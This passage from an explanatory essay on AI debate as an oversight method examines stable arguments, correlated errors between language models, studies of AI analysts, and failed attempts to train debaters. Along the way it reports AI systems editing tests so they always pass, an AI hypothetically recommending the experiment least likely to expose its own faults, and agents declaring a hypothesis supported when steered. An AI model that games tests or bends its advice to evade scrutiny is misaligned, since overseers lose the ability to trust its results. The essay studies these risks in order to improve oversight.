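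The highest rate, 75 per cent, came from combining each original result with its replication, as a meta-analysis would. This rate is probably too high, because Tyner and colleagues chose only claims with positive results, which tend to exaggerate the true effect. Positive results are also more likely to be published. In a sample of 200 papers, about 90 per cent of the results were significant. A vote that counts each published paper as one piece of evidence would have the same bias, even if the margin were wide enough to give a small ρ.

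## Does the redundancy extend to new questions and to evidence produced by AI?

Perrin published his fuller table of ways to count molecules in 1913, almost fifty years after Josef Loschmidt first estimated their size. Scientists have usually had decades to find separate support for the results in textbooks, and they have forgotten many results that lacked it. People who supervise AI systems will mostly need help with newer claims, which nobody has had time to check in several ways.

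Anyone who looks at established science to judge how often stable arguments exist faces a selection problem. Suppose laboratories report 100 findings, each from a single experiment, and 50 are true. Twenty years later, 40 of the true ones have support from several methods and appear in textbooks. Someone who samples the textbooks will find redundant support for every result, although none of the 100 findings had any when it was new.

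Experiments on debate have a similar bias, because researchers can score a debate only if they know the right answer. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes five experiments with 507 people, and more than 40 with language models, on ten scientific and technological discoveries. The design kept judges from answering from memory. But the discoveries had already been made, so debaters could argue from evidence that might not exist for an open question.

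### A new result from one instrument

In March 2014 the team running BICEP2, a telescope at the South Pole, announced a faint pattern in the oldest light in the universe and attributed it to gravitational waves from just after the Big Bang. BICEP2 observed at only one frequency, and dust in our own galaxy can produce a similar pattern. In early 2015 the team published a joint analysis with scientists from the Planck satellite, which had mapped the sky at several frequencies. After allowing for dust, they found no clear evidence of the waves.

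New results may have more trouble with the revised theorem's other condition, that the prover can answer every subclaim correctly, than with stability. If the announcement depended on six necessary claims, including one that dust contributed very little, its ρ was 6, so a debate in 2014 need not have failed for lack of stability. Years of further checks would have left ρ at 6, but the prover would have known more. A prover that is right about each claim 95 per cent of the time, independently, is right about all six only 74 per cent of the time. If it is right about each 99.5 per cent of the time, that rises to 97 per cent.

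A developer could get some warning of this. Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out that the prover's average reward shows whether training has succeeded. If ρ is 4 and there are three levels, a prover that is right 90 per cent of the time can earn an average reward of little more than 0.9/256 against a well-trained estimator. But an average can hide a failure on new questions. If 90 per cent of the training questions are settled and the rest are new, a prover that gets all the settled ones right and half the new ones wrong is still right 95 per cent of the time.

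AISI raises a related problem in the research agenda of its Alignment Project. The theorems available at the time gave no guarantee for questions without a perfect answer. AISI asks whether researchers could define honesty as something weaker than correctness, so that a debate would at least return the system's best guess.

### Advice on what to do next

Advice on which experiment to run is further still from a settled finding. Jacob Pfau's test about whether a textbook proves one theorem using another is meant to stand in for such advice, and he was understandably unsure what independent evidence would look like there. An honest prover might point out that the second theorem appears a few pages earlier and makes the proof much shorter. Both points depend on the same assumption, that the author prefers short proofs. If the author wanted to demonstrate a longer method, both would mislead the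 judge.

In Pfau's test, someone can at least check the book afterwards, but a team that chooses one experiment out of 20 rarely finds out what it would have learned from the other 19.

Several of the 20 may also be good choices, which creates a problem that stability does not address. AISI warns that where a task has no single correct answer, an AI system could select a plausible answer that causes harm. For example, it might always recommend the experiment least likely to expose its own faults, and each recommendation could still be judged reasonable in a debate. AISI would like a method that stops a system from using this freedom for its own purposes.

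Pfau expects that, even without debate, what language models learn on checkable tasks will carry over reasonably well to questions that are harder to check. He thinks the practical value of debate depends on the resources needed to make this transfer more reliable. Those resources increase steeply as arguments become less stable.

*Towards a Theory of Learnability via Debate* (2026) suggests that AI's advantage over people will probably come less from computation than from learning facts about the universe that people have not learned. A system that has learned such a fact from millions of small observations, as in Christiano's example of translation, may have no short argument to give a judge.

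### Producing the missing evidence

A prover needs only one stable decomposition, so if the existing evidence doesn't supply one, it could ask for new measurements or produce new evidence itself until it has one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of an AI system that proposes a change to a large program. Even a careful reader may miss a bug in the code, but the prover can write tests. Together, the tests can make it likely that the program works, even though no single test shows that it does.

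The prover's tests may repeat its mistakes, though. If it has misunderstood what a function should do, it will probably write tests that check for the wrong behaviour. The prover may also rig the tests. Li and colleagues mention AI systems that edited tests to make them always pass.

New scientific evidence varies enormously in how hard it is to get. A system can run another regression in seconds, but checking BICEP2's result required a satellite. More evidence lowers ρ only if it gives the prover a shorter route to the conclusion. It may therefore be most useful to request one measurement that settles a doubtful subclaim, such as one about the amount of dust, rather than many more measurements of the kind the prover already has.

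The judge still has to decide whether new evidence is independent of the old. AISI lists five questions under the heading "Independence of Evidence". It asks whether debate itself could settle disputes about independence, and how to recognise independence in practice. For the second, it suggests starting with fields such as engineering, mathematics and scientific research, and thinks the answer may differ between experimental databases and abstract arguments. It also asks which kind of independence the proofs need, for which topics that kind holds and how to test for it, and whether Bayesian methods could work with less independence.

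The question about proofs has become less pressing for prover-estimator debate since the 2026 revision dropped the assumption of independence. But the question of how to recognise independence in practice matters as much as before, because a judge who gets this wrong may accept a bad rule for combining the evidence.

The unstable step that AISI expects in most computations adds little to ρ, but with a new question it may be the hardest step to check. Medical researchers have had decades to agree on how to measure whether a drug prevents strokes, while a team working on something new may have to choose a measure before anyone knows which is best. AISI expects accidental mistakes at such steps to do less harm than deliberate ones, and hopes that a protocol could prevent the deliberate ones while requiring less stability. Nobody had proved this when AISI wrote.

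AISI's *Cognitive Science*, another part of the agenda, proposes trying prover-estimator debate with human participants. It also proposes experiments on how much small changes affect the results of oversight methods. Such experiments could measure stability directly on questions with no published literature.

### Do different language models make different mistakes?

A developer might hope to make AI-produced evidence more independent by using models from several companies. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) tested how different such models are, using the answers of 71 models on one public leaderboard of multiple-choice questions and 349 models on another. When two models on the first leaderboard both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time, compared with 33 per cent if they had chosen at random. On the second,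 the figures were 42 and 13 per cent.

Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, and so did more accurate models, even from different companies. A model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, although Kim and colleagues knew of no public information connecting them.

Some wrong answers are more tempting than others, so even people working separately would agree on them more often than chance. But a judge who counts agreeing models will be misled whatever the cause. Suppose two models are each right 80 per cent of the time, on questions with three wrong options. The table shows how likely they are to be wrong when they agree:

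| How the models err | Chance that both are wrong when they agree |
|---|---|
| Independently, choosing wrong answers at random | 2.0% |
| Independently, but with the same wrong answer 60% of the time | 3.6% |
| Both wrong on 12% of questions, with the same wrong answer 60% of the time | 9.1% |

In this example, it matters more whether the models get the same questions wrong than whether they choose the same wrong answer. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, used a measure that reflects both:

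(observed agreement − chance agreement)/(1 − chance agreement).

Goel and colleagues measured how much more often two models agree than they would by chance, which is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would agree. The measure is 0 for models that agree no more often than chance. Among 130 models, it rose with accuracy, even when they compared only models from different developers.

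Goel and colleagues also asked language models to mark other models' written answers. The markers favoured models whose mistakes resembled their own. One Qwen model marked a smaller Qwen model's answers right 71 per cent of the time and a Llama model's 67 per cent, although the Llama model had done better on multiple-choice questions with known answers, scoring 51 per cent to the smaller Qwen model's 41. Across all the models, the preference remained after the researchers allowed for accuracy.

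Both studies used multiple-choice questions and older models, so the exact figures may not apply to today's models or to open research questions. Li and Hai's 2026 estimate for very large committees of models suggests that the problem persists.

Using a different model for each debater would not be a simple solution, because the method needs a prover and estimator with similar knowledge. In the discussion below Brown-Cohen and Irving's post, Irving had in mind the same model, or similar ones, in both roles. But two copies of one model have the same blind spots, so something else, such as new observations or the human judge, would have to reveal a mistake they share.

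### AI systems as analysts

AI systems can also repeat the many-analyst studies of referees and immigration at much lower cost. In *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026) used four language models to run nearly 5,000 analyses of three datasets, including the one about referees. Another AI system checked each analysis and rejected a third of them. The remaining analyses still reached different conclusions about whether the data supported the hypothesis, and for one dataset even about the direction of the effect.

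Bertran and colleagues also varied the instructions, telling some analysts that the hypothesis was implausible and encouraging others to search for results that supported it. The share that found support differed between the two groups by 34 to 66 percentage points, depending on the dataset, and the instructions still made a difference among the analyses that passed the check. In pilot runs, some systems recalled the published findings instead of analysing the referee data. A judge who treated such a report as a new analysis would count the original study twice.

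In *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026) gave the immigration data to two AI coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, 20 times each. The agents' methods were at least as varied as those of the human teams, and their estimates were mostly similar. But the two agents' methods were more like each other than like the humans' methods.

Alizadeh and colleagues then told the agents to select the results that best fitted the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policies. Claude Code's estimates hardly changed, but the number of its runs that declared the hypothesis supported rose from 2 to 18 out of 20. Twelve of the 20 plans did not state what would count as support, and at least ten of those 12 runs declared the hypothesis supported. For Codex, the number rose only from 3 to 5. This is a reason to use the estimates as the subclaims and agree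 beforehand on the rule for combining them, as prover-estimator debate requires, instead of counting the agents' verdicts.

Even estimates can mislead a judge who does not know how the agents chose their methods. Gao and Xiao (2026), in *When AI Analysts Disagree*, had 150 Claude agents test six hypotheses about trading in an American stock market fund between 2015 and 2024. Agents that measured trading volume in dollars typically found that it rose by about 6 per cent a year, while those that counted shares found that it fell by almost 5 per cent. Only 60 of the 150 Claude agents counted shares, but 34 of 35 Codex agents did. The result of a vote on whether volume had risen could therefore have depended on which company's agents took part.

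All 150 Claude agents fitted the same type of trend regression. In an earlier study of similar questions, 58 per cent of human teams used a different approach, which none of the agents tried. Gao and Xiao acknowledge that their instructions may have encouraged the agents to choose this regression. If the regression was a poor choice, even unanimous agreement among the agents would not have revealed that.

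The agents then read AI reviews of their work, but this hardly changed how much they disagreed. After they saw the five highest-rated reports, the spread among agents that settled on the same measure shrank by 80 to 99 per cent. Gao and Xiao attribute this mainly to imitation. On trading volume, most of the agents that had used dollars switched to shares, and most of those that had used shares switched to dollars. In trial runs that did not isolate the agents from one another, some found and copied other agents' work. A judge who sees only the final reports could mistake this kind of agreement for independent support.

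Gao and Xiao concluded that examining the choices systematically is better than counting agents. In their method, one agent lists the possible choices in a published analysis, another rejects the invalid ones, and a program runs combinations of the rest. They applied it to ten published papers, at a cost of $28 to $96 each. In most of the papers, the results usually kept their direction but often lost their statistical significance, much as Brodeur found with human teams. In five of the papers, the data did not support an explicit claim that the result was robust.

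This makes it easy to check how far a new result depends on the analyst's choices, but the list may still miss some choices. *ForkSCOPE* (2026) reports that about a third of 1,120 items recovered from Bertran and colleagues' analyses did not fit the categories prepared for them. Some choices are easy to overlook. *Same Prompt, Different Outcomes* (2026) traces some of the differences between AI analyses to how a program breaks ties when sorting records. The agents also use the same data for every combination they try, so the result is still one line of evidence.

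### Attempts to train the debaters

Even if stable arguments exist, AI systems might not learn to find them. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) describe what they call the first full attempt to train prover-estimator debate. They used language models with one billion parameters, very small by current standards, on multiple-choice questions about long passages. The prover split the claim that an answer was correct into subclaims, and a stronger language model judged the last one.

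Neither the estimator nor the prover learned much. The estimator's accuracy stayed at around 60 per cent. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and training barely changed its behaviour. Models with three and eight billion parameters did little better. In a sample debate from the three-billion-parameter model, the subclaims drifted away from the original claim, and the estimator gave each subclaim a probability near 50 per cent.

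Guan and Hou think the main problem is that training does not reliably lead models to the strategies the theory rewards. They describe this as more than a matter of scale, but they also list the models' small size among the likely causes, and the experiment cannot separate the two explanations. They say the experiment does not refute the theory.

The experiment also provides little evidence about scientific questions. The prover never learned to split claims coherently, so the experiment could not show whether stable splits were available. The answers were in the passages, so there was little room for the separate measurements and methods that support a scientific conclusion. The debates were short, and Guan and Hou did not test for obfuscated arguments. To reflect the stability requirement, they had the stronger model check each final subclaim several times and took the majority answer.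 Repeated checks can reduce random mistakes about a subclaim, but they do not make the split more stable.

Other debate experiments in 2026 had better results, but on questions that are easier to mark. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, in *When does debate help a weak judge*, compared debate with advice from a single AI system on problems in code, logic and mathematics. Debate helped a weaker AI judge more than the advice did, provided the judge was capable enough. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) leaves "fuzzy" tasks, whose answers can't be marked automatically, for future work.

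Researchers could avoid the selection problem by holding debates about new findings while replications were still under way, then scoring the debates against the results. Replications can be wrong too, but neither the debaters nor the judge could rely on support that arrived after the debate.
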